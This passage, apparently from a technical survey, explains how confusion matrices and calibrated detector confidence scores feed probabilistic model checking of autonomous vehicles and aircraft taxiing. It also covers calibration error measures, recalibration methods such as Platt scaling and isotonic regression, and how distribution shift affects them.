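Multiplying 0.339 by 0.107 assumes that errors in position and heading are independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues chose this to keep the model simple, and note that a matrix for position and heading together would be more precise. The model also assumes that the network never reports a plane pointing left as pointing right, an error that did not occur in any of the 2,101 test images. The rate of this error could still be as high as 0.14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

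### The run-time check and the confidence intervals

Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a run-time check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. They applied decision-tree learning to 5,554 other images to find patterns of neuron activity that go with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. Of the 11,108 test images, 9,125 (82.1 per cent) pass the check. When an image fails, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten failures in a row.

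The model with the check uses a new confusion matrix, built only from images that pass. Accuracy on the heading rises from 70 to 76 per cent, and the calculated probabilities of leaving the taxiway and of turning too far both fall. The calculated probability of aborting is tiny because the model gives every new image the same 0.821 chance of passing, and ten independent failures in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. But if low sun caused the first failure, the next image will probably fail too, and the system would abort much more often than calculated.

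All these probabilities are estimates from a limited number of images. Only 398 images show the plane far to the left, for instance, so the estimated 0.254 chance of a correct report there has a margin of error of about 0.04. To see how such errors affect the result, Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT, a model checker that takes the counts themselves as input. FACT first derives a formula for the satisfaction probability in terms of the unknown transition probabilities. It then uses the counts to find a confidence interval for each transition probability, and searches these intervals for the lowest and highest values of the formula.

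This is much harder than computing a single number. PRISM needed less than a tenth of a second for a horizon of N = 30 steps, while FACT could not get beyond N = 4 in two hours. Even for N = 4, Păsăreanu and colleagues had to leave out every transition that they had never observed. They could check the effect of this only for the easiest query at N = 3, where it made very little difference. The intervals therefore cover only the start of a taxi run, and the results for longer runs have none. (Interval Markov decision processes, which a later section covers, handle uncertain probabilities differently.)

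FACT's intervals account for having too few test images, but not for the images being unrepresentative. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes no distribution shift, and that the test images are independent samples of those the camera will capture in use. A matrix row does not depend on how often its state occurs, but it does depend on the mix of images within that state, so a row estimated mostly from images taken at noon may be wrong at dusk.

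In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split TaxiNet's images by lighting and found that the network reported the heading correctly in 91 per cent of bright images but only 54 per cent of dark ones. For a plane that very probably starts centred and straight, they calculated that the worst-case probability of straying too far from the centre line within 40 steps was 0.030 in bright light and 0.551 in the dark. A single matrix for all the images gave 0.307, which is about ten times the figure for bright light and just over half the figure for darkness.

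### A car, a pedestrian and a consistency proof

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, had earlier built a Markov chain from a confusion matrix for a car approaching a sidewalk. The sidewalk holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing, and this does not change during a run. The car must stop for a pedestrian and must not stop otherwise. At each step its controller treats the detector's latest report as true. The probability that the car moves from state s₁ to state s₂ is the sum of the matrix entries for all reports that would make the controller take that step:

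$$\Pr(s_1, s_2) = \sum_{y \in O(s_1, s_2)} C(y, x_e)$$

where x_e is what is really on the sidewalk, O(s₁, s₂) is the set of those reports, and C(y, x_e) is the probability of report y given x_e.

Their main theoretical result is that the chain is consistent. They define the probability that the car meets its requirement directly from the confusion matrix, and prove that a model checker will compute the same probability from the chain. Constructing the chain therefore adds no error. The proof takes the matrix as given and assumes that the detector's errors are independent from frame to frame.

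In one of their examples, the detector reports a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as an object with probability 2/15 and as an empty sidewalk with probability 3/15. A car that starts at top speed has to brake at every step to stop in time. It brakes for both pedestrians and objects, so it needs nine reports of either, followed by a correct one. The probability of this is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.0895, so the car would fail to stop in time about nine times out of ten. (The paper prints 0.895, apparently a misplaced decimal point.)

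Each chain describes one true state of the sidewalk. Badithela and colleagues note that they would need to know how often each true state occurs to get a single probability for the car's overall behaviour. That base rate is then a separate number that anyone can inspect or change, whereas a confidence score already has the base rate of some dataset mixed in.

The separate chains also show that the requirements conflict. If the detector's threshold is lowered, it reports more of the real pedestrians, so the car stops for them more often. But the car also stops more often when no one is there, which breaks the other requirement. Badithela and colleagues conclude that no detector setting is best for both, so the choice has to depend on the whole system.

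### Matrices for distances and propositions

*Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter based on this paper and a 2023 sequel by the same three researchers, applies the method to a real detector. The detector is PointPillars, which finds objects in laser scans, and the data are the 6,019 validation scans of nuScenes. Since a car gets closer to an object as it drives, the chapter counts a separate matrix for each range of distances. The matrices give the following shares of correctly reported objects:

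| Distance | Pedestrians | Vehicles and other obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 m | 64% | 90% |
| 11–20 m | 66% | 86% |
| 21–30 m | 62% | 77% |
| 31–40 m | 60% | 69% |
| 41–50 m | no data | 62% |

For obstacles, a single matrix would be too pessimistic near the car and too optimistic far away. For pedestrians, distance makes little difference.

Counting individual objects can also be too strict. Suppose five pedestrians are crossing together and the detector finds each with probability 0.63, independently of the others. It finds all five with probability 0.10, but at least one with probability 0.99, and detecting one is enough to make the car stop. The chapter therefore introduces proposition-labelled matrices, which count how often the detector is right about whether "there is a pedestrian" is true. These come from whole groups of objects, so they do not assume that the detector misses each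 pedestrian independently.

However, groups that are too large make the result too favourable. A laser scanner scans in all directions, so a correctly reported pedestrian behind the car would make the proposition true even if the detector missed the one in front. The chapter therefore divides the surroundings into patches about as wide as a car and evaluates the proposition in each. For scenes within 10 metres that contain only pedestrians, this lowers the share of correct reports from 72 to 65 per cent. The resulting probability that the car stops lies between the probabilities obtained from the object counts and from the large groups.

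All these probabilities are far below the safety levels that developers often want, which allow failure rates of only one in a million to one in a billion. The chapter attributes this partly to the detector, which uses only laser data, and partly to the lack of tracking. The car in the model reacts only to the latest report, whereas a real car also keeps track of pedestrians it detected a moment ago.

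### Missed objects have no score

The nuScenes counts also show why the scores of reported boxes don't give P(report | state). PointPillars made 18,123 pedestrian reports, of which 14,884, or 82 per cent, were correct. If its scores were perfectly calibrated, they would average 0.82 over these reports. But of the 23,500 pedestrians in the dataset, the detector reported 650 as obstacles and missed 7,966 (34 per cent) altogether.

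None of those 7,966 pedestrians has a score, so the detector could have produced the same 18,123 boxes with the same scores if it had missed 100 pedestrians or 50,000. A recalibration map fitted to the reported boxes can't reveal the miss rate either. Finding it requires comparing the reports with labels made independently of the detector. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026), for example, counts correct reports, false reports and misses against labelled objects, with a score threshold of 0.3 and a maximum distance of 2 metres between the reported and true positions. A different threshold would give a different miss rate, so a confusion matrix is valid only for the settings used to produce it.

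Labels can have gaps too. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains that the official nuScenes evaluation excludes labelled objects that returned no laser or radar signal. A miss rate calculated under those rules omits some of the hardest objects to detect.

A vision-language model that answers "is a pedestrian present?" does give a score for every image, including those where it answers no. In principle, perfectly calibrated scores are enough to calculate a miss rate. Suppose 100 images score 0.9 and count as reports, while 900 score 0.02 and do not. The first group should contain 90 pedestrian images and the second 18, so the model misses 18 of 108, or 17 per cent. But if the true frequency in the second group is 0.05, that group contains 45 pedestrian images and the true miss rate is 33 per cent, so an error of 0.03 in the low scores makes the true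 rate twice the calculated one.

### A score as a check on the report

In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) use confidence scores in a closed-loop model without treating them as transition probabilities. They describe a network's raw softmax output as "typically a poor estimate" of the true probabilities, so they recalibrate it first. They then use it only to separate reports with a confidence of at least 0.8 from the rest. A second, optional check tests whether small changes to the input would change the network's answer. They calculate the transition probabilities by counting how often each combination of report and check results occurs for each true state.

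One of their examples is a robot that has to decide at a waypoint whether to continue or wait for another moving machine to pass. A network predicts whether the two are on a collision course. With the confidence check alone, their counts from 49,000 test samples give these probabilities:

| True situation | "Collision", confident | "Collision", not confident | "Clear", confident | "Clear", not confident |
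|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Clear | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.20 |

The confident reports are right 95 per cent of the time overall, but most of them are "clear". A confident "collision" is right only 65 per cent of the time in the test data, where 11 per cent of samples are collision courses. Calinescu and colleagues set that base rate at 25 per cent in their model of the robot, which raises the 65 per cent to 82 by Bayes' rule. The probabilities in the table stay the same, so the same counts can be used for both populations.

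The method then searches for the best controller by varying, in steps of 0.1, the controller's probability of waiting for each of the four combinations in the table. PRISM evaluates every version, and the search keeps those that avoid collisions with probability at least 0.9 and offer the best trade-offs between safety and travel time. Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding another check can never make the best available controller worse, because a controller can always ignore it. In their experiments, controllers that used the checks came closer to what perfect perception would allow.

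They also tested controllers designed on the assumption that the network's outputs are correct, and found that these performed differently than predicted. For the robot, the predictions were too pessimistic, because the network recognises 91 per cent of collision courses but only 78 per cent of clear ones, and its false alarms make collisions seem more common than they are. In their other example, a system that alerts inattentive drivers, none of the controllers designed this way met the limits on risk and nuisance.

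The guarantees hold only if the test data represent the conditions in which the system operates. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a vision system trained in summer and used in snow. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) proposes updating the network and its error figures during operation and computing a new controller from them.

### When P(state | image) is the right quantity

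For a recorded video, the model needs P(state | image), because the image is fixed, no controller reacts to it, and the question is whether it contains a pedestrian. The frameworks that search or grade videos therefore start from the right kind of probability, even if their estimates of it are inaccurate.

A vehicle deciding what to do now also needs P(state | image), but it usually knows more than the image shows. It can combine the latest report with a belief, a probability for each possible state based on everything observed so far. Suppose TaxiNet's earlier reports and the plane's movements put the probability that the plane is straight at 0.95, with 0.025 each for left and right. The network now reports "left". Bayes' rule, with the belief in place of the base rate, gives

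$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{report left}) = \frac{0.957 \times 0.025}{0.304 \times 0.95 + 0.957 \times 0.025 + 0.107 \times 0.025} \approx 0.08$$

The test set's figure for the same report was 0.46. A controller that used it would ignore all the earlier evidence that the plane was straight.

A calibrated score can also update a belief, but only after removing the base rate it contains. The correction multiplies the score for each state by the current probability of that state divided by its base rate in the calibration data, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if a detector calibrated on images of which half contained pedestrians gives a pedestrian score of 0.8 on a road where the current belief is 0.1, the products are 0.8 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.16 for "present" and 0.2 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.36 for "absent". The updated probability of a pedestrian is then 0.16 / 0.52 = 0.31. This correction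 assumes that pedestrians, and scenes without them, look the same on the new road as in the calibration data.

None of the confusion-matrix models described here tracks such a belief. The thesis chapter leaves it to future work, and Calinescu and colleagues decided against a model with beliefs because existing model checkers could not handle their combination of requirements. A model that tracked beliefs would need both probabilities. It would use P(state | image), corrected for the vehicle's prior information, to estimate where a run starts, and P(report | state) for every later step, because no image exists yet for those steps.

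## Do detector scores match observed frequencies on familiar data?

Even where a model needs P(state | image), a confidence score supplies it only if the score is calibrated. Detectors are most likely to be calibrated on familiar data, meaning new images from the same source as their training images. Without adjustment, some detectors' scores on such data are within a few percentage points of the observed frequencies, while others are off by ten or more. A recalibration map usually removes most of the gap. How useful this agreement is for model checking depends on what the researchers counted as correct and which detections they left out.

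### Why a score could be a probability

The case for reading scores as probabilities rests on the fact that the negative log-likelihood, also known as cross-entropy, is lowest on average at the true conditional probabilities. For a single yes-or-no proposition this takes one line to prove. Suppose that a share p of all images with the same appearance contain a pedestrian, and that the network gives each of them the score q. The average penalty is

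$$L(q) = -p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q), \qquad L'(q) = \frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the penalty is smallest at q = p. When p = 0.7, the penalty is 0.61 at q = 0.7, 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the score and the outcome, is another proper scoring rule.

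The proof assumes that training averages the loss over the whole population, that the network can represent the true probabilities, and that training finds the minimum. Real detectors train on a limited number of images, and many use a loss other than plain cross-entropy.

### Why trained detectors depart from the ideal

A training set normally contains each image only once, with a label of 0 or 1. If the label is 1, the penalty −ln q keeps falling as the score q approaches 1. A network large enough to memorise its training images can therefore lower its training loss by pushing every score to an extreme, and its scores on new images will then exceed its accuracy. Guo and colleagues found this overconfidence in modern image classifiers in 2017. One countermeasure is label smoothing, which replaces the 0 and 1 labels with less extreme targets. With three classes, the setting used in *Probabilistic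 Approach for Road-Users Detection* (Melotti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lowers the target for the right class from 1 to 0.87.

Focal loss pushes scores the other way. Most of an image is easy background, so this loss reduces the weight of easy examples by multiplying each penalty by a power of the probability given to the wrong answer. This focuses training on hard examples, but the score that minimizes the average penalty is no longer the true probability. With the common exponent of 2 and a true probability of 0.9, that score is about 0.69. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) suggests that focal loss helps detection but may hinder calibration.

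The rules that pair boxes with objects also affect the scores. During DETR's training, an algorithm pairs each labelled object with exactly one candidate box, and the loss pushes the unpaired boxes towards "no object", even those that fit the object well. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, prove that the loss is lowest when one candidate per object has a calibrated score and the rest score zero, and they found much the same pattern in trained detectors. A low "pedestrian" score can therefore come from an ambiguous image or from a surplus box around a clear pedestrian, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the score alone.

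DETR's training also gives "no object" errors a weight w of only about 0.1. If a candidate has probability P of being the one paired with the object, Park and colleagues show that its best object score is

$$s^* = \frac{P}{P + w(1-P)}$$

With P = 0.5, this gives 0.91 when w = 0.1 and 0.5 when w = 1, so the low weight accounts for the whole overstatement.

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2024) reports the error that this formula predicts. DETR's scores were too high for objects and too low for background, and retraining the last layers with a larger background weight improved calibration. On a test with two animal classes, however, the best weight was 8.6 rather than 1, so the formula can be only part of the explanation.

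Faster R-CNN and many other detectors draw several boxes around the same object. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes the boxes that overlap it. Suppose 20 pedestrians have four boxes each, 20 false alarms have one box each, and all 100 boxes score 0.8. Eighty of the 100 boxes are on pedestrians, so the scores are calibrated. After the clean-up, 20 correct boxes and 20 false alarms remain, so only half of the boxes that score 0.8 are correct.

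Huseljic and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN's object scores were too low before post-processing, which includes discarding low-score boxes, and too high after it. On the two-animal test, an error measure covering every class rose from 0.077 to 0.140, while one covering only the highest-scoring class fell from 0.080 to 0.061. Looking only at the top score would therefore suggest that post-processing reduced the error.

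### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To measure calibration, researchers sort a detector's outputs into bins of similar scores, then compare the average score in each bin with the share of outputs that were correct. A reliability diagram plots each bin's average score on the horizontal axis and its share correct on the vertical axis. If the detector is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. *Can We Trust You?* (2019) explains that points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence.

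The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{N_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{average score}_m - \text{share correct}_m\,\bigr|$$

N is the number of outputs and N_m the number in bin m. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 detections:

| Scores | Detections | Average score | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00–0.25 | 700 | 0.10 | 56 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
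| 0.25–0.50 | 100 | 0.40 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.50–0.75 | 100 | 0.60 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.75–1.00 | 100 | 0.90 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The ECE is only 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) = 0.059, even though detections with a score of 0.9 are wrong 30 per cent of the time. The low-score bin has the most weight because it holds most of the detections. Adding 9,000 false boxes with scores of practically zero would reduce the ECE to 0.006 without changing any of the scores that matter. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) describes an alternative, the average calibration error, which gives every bin the same weight and is about 0.12 in this example.

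A bin can hide errors even when it contains enough data. Suppose half the detections in the top bin score 0.8 and are always right, while the other half score 1.0 and are right 80 per cent of the time. The average score and the share correct are both 0.9, so the gap between them is zero, although every score is off by 0.2.

Discarding low-score boxes before measuring can also make a detector look better calibrated than it is. Most evaluations keep only boxes that score above 0.30. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) compared five detectors and found that RS R-CNN had the worst calibration with a cut-off of 0.30 and the best with a cut-off of 0.70. Park and colleagues point out that discarding nearly every box could give the lowest error, because objects without a box do not count. A detector that reports one obvious pedestrian with a score of 0.99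 and misses 99 others has an ECE of 0.01.

Their own measure averages over the labelled objects instead of the boxes. For each object, it averages the class scores of all boxes that overlap the object sufficiently and computes the Brier score of that average. An object without such a box receives a penalty of 1. The measure therefore accounts for misses, but it mixes calibration with detection ability, so a modeller cannot read it as the typical error of a score.

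### What counts as a correct detection

An image classifier only has to name the right class, but a detector also has to place a box, and calibration measures differ in how they account for the box. Küppers and colleagues introduced the detection calibration error (D-ECE), which can sort boxes into bins by position and size as well as by score. They found that the error grew towards the edges of the image, which a single average would hide. Later evaluations often bin by score alone, but they still use an overlap threshold to determine whether a box is correct.

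Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, objected that such measures ignore how well the box fits. Their localisation-aware error (LaECE) compares the score with the share of correct boxes multiplied by the average overlap of those boxes, separately for each class. Kuzucu and colleagues removed the threshold, so that the score should simply equal the overlap. Take two boxes around cars, with overlaps of 0.74 and 0.48:

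| Measure | Ideal score for overlap 0.74 | Ideal score for overlap 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| D-ECE with a threshold of 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| LaECE with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.74 | 0 |
| LaECE without a threshold | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Both places contain a car, so the ideal probability that a car is present is 1 for each. A modeller who wants that probability should be most wary of localisation-aware measures, because a score can be perfect by these measures and still describe only how well the box fits.

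The overlap rule also penalises the same position error more heavily on small objects. If a person is 60 pixels wide, a box shifted 3 pixels sideways still has an overlap of 0.90. If the person is 6 pixels wide, the same shift gives 0.33, and the detection counts as an error. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) argues that the rule fails altogether for tiny people in infrared images from drones. In 3D detection, *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) follows the nuScenes rule, which uses the distance between the centres of the two boxes. A recalibrated score estimates the probability that a detection is correct under whichever rule was used to label the data for recalibration.

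### Three ways to recalibrate

Fitting a recalibration map doesn't require retraining the detector, but it does require labelled images from outside the training set. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) warns that a detector calibrated on its own training images is not necessarily calibrated on others.

**Temperature scaling** divides all logits by one number T before the softmax:

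$$s_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Temperature scaling chooses the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood on the held-out images. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, setting T to 2 lowers the top score from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the classes never changes. Temperature scaling is limited for detectors with sigmoid scores because it cannot change a score of 0.5.

**Platt scaling** adds a shift, which removes that limitation:

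$$s_{\text{new}} = \sigma\bigl(a\,\sigma^{-1}(s) + b\bigr)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid, and the procedure fits a and b the same way as T. The steep logistic curve of Yang and colleagues has the same form but takes the raw score as input instead of the logit.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower frequency. It finds the non-decreasing function g with the smallest squared error, where y is 1 for a correct detection and 0 for an error:

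$$\min_{g\ \text{non-decreasing}} \sum_i \bigl(y_i - g(s_i)\bigr)^2$$

An algorithm sorts the detections by score and averages neighbouring outcomes that are in the wrong order. If five detections with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the second and third outcomes are out of order. Both are replaced by 0.5, so the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

In theory, isotonic regression has an advantage over Platt scaling. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves that its forecasts for yes-or-no outcomes become calibrated as data accumulate. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) constructs a case in which Platt scaling stays miscalibrated even with unlimited data, because the true relationship between scores and outcomes does not have a shape that Platt scaling's formula can fit.

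But isotonic regression has a weakness, as the five-detection example shows. It assigns exactly 0 or 1 at the ends of the scale whenever the held-out data there are all wrong or all right. *Beyond ECE* (2026) compared isotonic regression with Platt scaling on 15 datasets, using classifiers that were not object detectors. Confidence was too high on wrong answers on 6 datasets with raw scores, 11 after isotonic regression and 3 after Platt scaling. In a video automaton, a fitted value of exactly 1 does the same harm as rounding a score up to 1. A modeller who needs to estimate small failure probabilities might therefore prefer Platt scaling even where its ECE is worse.

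Both methods need many labels. If 45 of 50 held-out boxes with scores near 0.9 are correct, the 95 per cent margin of error for the true frequency is about 8 percentage points, and reducing it to 0.8 points takes 5,000 boxes. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) warns that isotonic regression can overfit small samples. Models that use published maps rarely account for these margins, so the satisfaction probability looks more certain than the data allow.

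### Measurements for current detectors

Much of the recent evidence comes from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes. Kuzucu and colleagues split its 5,000 validation images in half, fitted the maps on one half and tested them on the other. Penquitt and colleagues measured six detectors on four datasets, including all 5,000 COCO validation images. They used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. All errors in the table are in percentage points.

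| Detector on COCO | Measure | Raw | After Platt | After isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR (Kuzucu and colleagues) | D-ECE, scores above 0.30 | 12.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Grounding DINO (Kuzucu and colleagues) | LaECE, no threshold | 13.8 | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| Grounding DINO (Penquitt and colleagues) | ECE, overlap of 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| YOLOv8-L (Penquitt and colleagues) | ECE, overlap of 0.5 | 9.8 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
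| RT-DETR-L (Penquitt and colleagues) | ECE, overlap of 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

Raw scores can closely match observed frequencies. RT-DETR's are off by 1 percentage point on average. Penquitt and colleagues found raw errors between 0.6 and 9.8 points across 24 combinations of detector and dataset, and both recalibration methods reduced the error in every case. Huseljic and colleagues measured a top-class error of 4.6 points for DETR on all of COCO, but they counted "no object" as a class, and most of DETR's candidates are easy background.

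Some of the miscalibration in earlier studies came from poor training. Several studies had trained Deformable DETR on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, with settings meant for the much larger COCO dataset. This gave a D-ECE of 13.8 points. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained the detector four times as long on larger images, the error fell to 2.9 points without recalibration. This result is hard to reconcile with the simple view that more training leads to more memorising and more overconfidence.

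Recalibration also did better than methods that build calibration into training. The best of these, Cal-DETR, had a D-ECE of 8.7 points on COCO, against 0.9 for an ordinary Deformable DETR with Platt scaling. But the 0.9 holds only for the definition of "correct" used in the fit. The same recalibrated scores had an error of 16.3 points on the localisation-aware measure with a threshold of 0.5, worse than the 13.2 of the raw scores. A modeller therefore needs to know which definition a recalibration map was fitted to before relying on its reported error.

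The errors of 0.02 points in the table also need some caution. Detectors produce many boxes with scores close to zero, nearly all of them false, and these can pull the average error down, as the 9,000 extra boxes did in the made-up example. Even the error of 0.9 points above a cut-off of 0.30 is an average over easy and hard scores. If detections that score above 0.99 are wrong 2 per cent of the time instead of 0.5 per cent, the average error barely changes, but the failure rate in the model is only a quarter of the true rate.

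Open-vocabulary detectors such as Grounding DINO can give scores that are too low. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (Soon and Hsieh, 2026) reports this for 56,630 detections on COCO with scores of at least 0.05. The problem was worst for small objects, for which the gap averaged 0.38 but the ECE was only 0.10. The two figures can differ this much only if most detections have scores where the gap is small, so the ECE again gives little idea of how wrong the other scores are.

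Yang and colleagues had found the opposite error in Grounded-SAM, whose raw scores near 0.5 were far too high. They gave the detector a long list of labels to choose from, whereas Soon and Hsieh searched for one category at a time. The wording of the query also affects the score. For the same image and box, the average score for large objects fell from 0.40 for a specific query such as "a dog" to 0.19 for "an object". *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) reports that the same object can score 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15 under another. A recalibration map for such a detector is therefore valid only for the prompts used to fit it, even on the same images.

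Vision-language models can also output a confidence in words. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) tested several on interactive visual grounding, the task of linking language to objects in an image. Across models, ECE and accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.96, so more accurate models tended strongly to have lower ECE. The paper relies mainly on reliability diagrams instead, which can distinguish a weak model from an overconfident one. When a modeller chooses between vision-language models, a lower ECE may mean only that a model answers more questions correctly.

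### Empty regions and missing labels

Safety requirements often concern the absence of an object, such as "no pedestrian is on the crossing", but the boxes a detector reports give no direct probability of absence. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) includes empty places in its definition of calibration by treating a missing box as a score of 0, which is correct only if no object is there.

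*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tested how well the scores of Faster R-CNN and another detector, CenterNet, predict whether a region is empty. For test regions of size 1,000, where a size of 1 is a single pixel, the ECE was 0.99 with raw scores, 0.54 after temperature scaling and 0.002 after Platt scaling. However, when the test regions differed in size from those used to fit the Platt scaling, the error returned to about its original level. The fit reflected how often regions of one size are empty, but the size of a crossing seen from a moving car changes in every frame.

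The labels used to judge whether a detection is correct are incomplete. Penquitt and colleagues had experts search samples of images for unlabelled objects, which made up 13 per cent of the visible objects in COCO and 42 per cent in KITTI, a set of driving scenes. The KITTI figure includes areas that the original annotators deliberately skipped. A detection of an unlabelled pedestrian counts as a false alarm. Suppose 100 boxes score 0.9, 90 of them are on real pedestrians, and a tenth of those pedestrians have no label. Only 81 boxes count as correct, so a calibrated score looks overconfident by 9 percentage points, and a recalibration map fitted to these labels would lower it to 0.81. The effect is probably smaller at high scores, because most unlabelled objects are small, partly hidden or in dense groups.

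## What happens to calibration when conditions change?

A recalibration map records how often a detector was right on one set of labelled images. Under distribution shift, when the images in use differ from that set, the map can be wrong even though the detector is the same. Suppose detections with a score of 0.9 are right 90 per cent of the time in clear weather and 62 per cent of the time in fog. A model that uses the clear-weather figure calculates the probability of three independent errors in a row as 0.1³ = 0.001. In fog it is 0.38³, or about 0.055. The 28-percentage-point error in the input therefore makes the result too low by a factor of about 55.

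### Three kinds of shift

Let X be the image and Y the truth of a proposition about it. Their joint probability can be split in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

The kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of images | How likely the proposition is, given the image | More wet roads |
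| Base-rate shift | How often the proposition is true | What images look like when it is true, and when it is false | A school street instead of a motorway |
| Concept shift | How likely the proposition is, given the image | Possibly the images themselves | New labelling rules count a person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist |

Covariate shift can make a calibration map inaccurate because the map uses only the score. Easy and hard images can get the same score, and the map returns their average accuracy in the calibration data. Suppose detections with a score of 0.9 are right 92 per cent of the time on dry roads and 72 per cent on wet ones. If 90 per cent of these detections in the calibration data come from dry roads, the map returns 0.90. In a rainy month, when half of them come from wet roads, the correct figure is 0.82.

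A change in the base rate affects every score. For example, if the share of images with a pedestrian falls from a half to a tenth, Bayes' rule turns a calibrated 0.9 into 0.5. The odds behind every score change by the same factor, which shifts every logit by the same amount, so Platt scaling can make this correction exactly if it works on logits. A logistic curve fitted to raw scores, such as Yang and colleagues', cannot make it exactly. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) proves this limitation for a model that is perfect on training data with an altered class balance.

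Under concept shift, the correct answer for the same image changes, so old labels can be misleading. *On Calibrating Semantic Segmentation Models* (2022) reports that, for networks that label every pixel of an image, calibration was worst when the old and new datasets had different sets of labels. In one of these cases, the images changed from simulated street scenes (SYNTHIA) to real ones (Cityscapes), so their appearance differed too.

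Real changes often combine several kinds. Fog alters the images, but it may also keep pedestrians at home.

### What can be corrected without new labels

If only the mix of images has changed, old labelled images can stand in for new ones once they have the right weights. For any quantity ℓ that depends on an image and its label, such as the loss used to fit a map,

$$E_{\text{new}}[\ell(X,Y)] = E_{\text{old}}[w(X)\,\ell(X,Y)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

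For the rainy month, each old dry-road detection gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each old wet-road detection a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted share of correct detections is then 0.82, the correct figure for that month. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) uses this kind of weighting to adapt Platt and temperature scaling. The weighted estimate is less certain because half of it depends on only 100 wet-road detections out of 1,000, and their 72 per cent accuracy has a margin of error of about 9 points.

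For real images, nobody knows the weights. A common way to estimate them is to train a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an image probability d of being new, the weight is d/(1 − d). The correction therefore depends on the calibration of another classifier. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) compared estimated and true weights for several shifts in a dataset of dry beans. With logistic regression, the rank correlation was 0.98 or 0.99 for shifts labelled "benign", but only 0.56 to 0.61 for shifts labelled by how hard or easy the examples were. The second group matters more here because a shift towards harder images makes a detector's scores too high.

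Weighting also requires the old data to contain every kind of image that occurs in the new data. If no calibration image shows fog, weighting cannot correct for fog in the new data.

A new base rate can be estimated from the detector's reports alone, provided its error rates have not changed. Let r be the share of new images with a report, t the share of pedestrian images that lead to a report, and f the false-alarm rate. Then r = tπ + f(1 − π), where π is the new base rate, so

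$$\pi = \frac{r - f}{t - f}$$

A detector has a true positive rate t of 0.9 and a false positive rate f of 0.05. If it reports a pedestrian in 13.5 per cent of new images, then π, the proportion of images that contain a pedestrian, is 0.10, and the detector misses a pedestrian in 1 per cent of all images. But if fog has lowered t to 0.475 and left f unchanged, the same report rate means that π is 0.20, and the detector misses a pedestrian in 10.5 per cent of all images.

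No method can correct calibration under arbitrary shift using only unlabelled images. Two cities could produce exactly the same distribution of images, yet detections with a score of 0.9 could be right 90 per cent of the time in one city and 62 per cent in the other. A method that receives only unlabelled images gets the same input in both cities, so it must return the same calibration map, which is wrong by at least 14 points in at least one of them. Any correction without new labels therefore needs an assumption about how the old labels relate to the new images, and unlabelled images alone cannot confirm that assumption.

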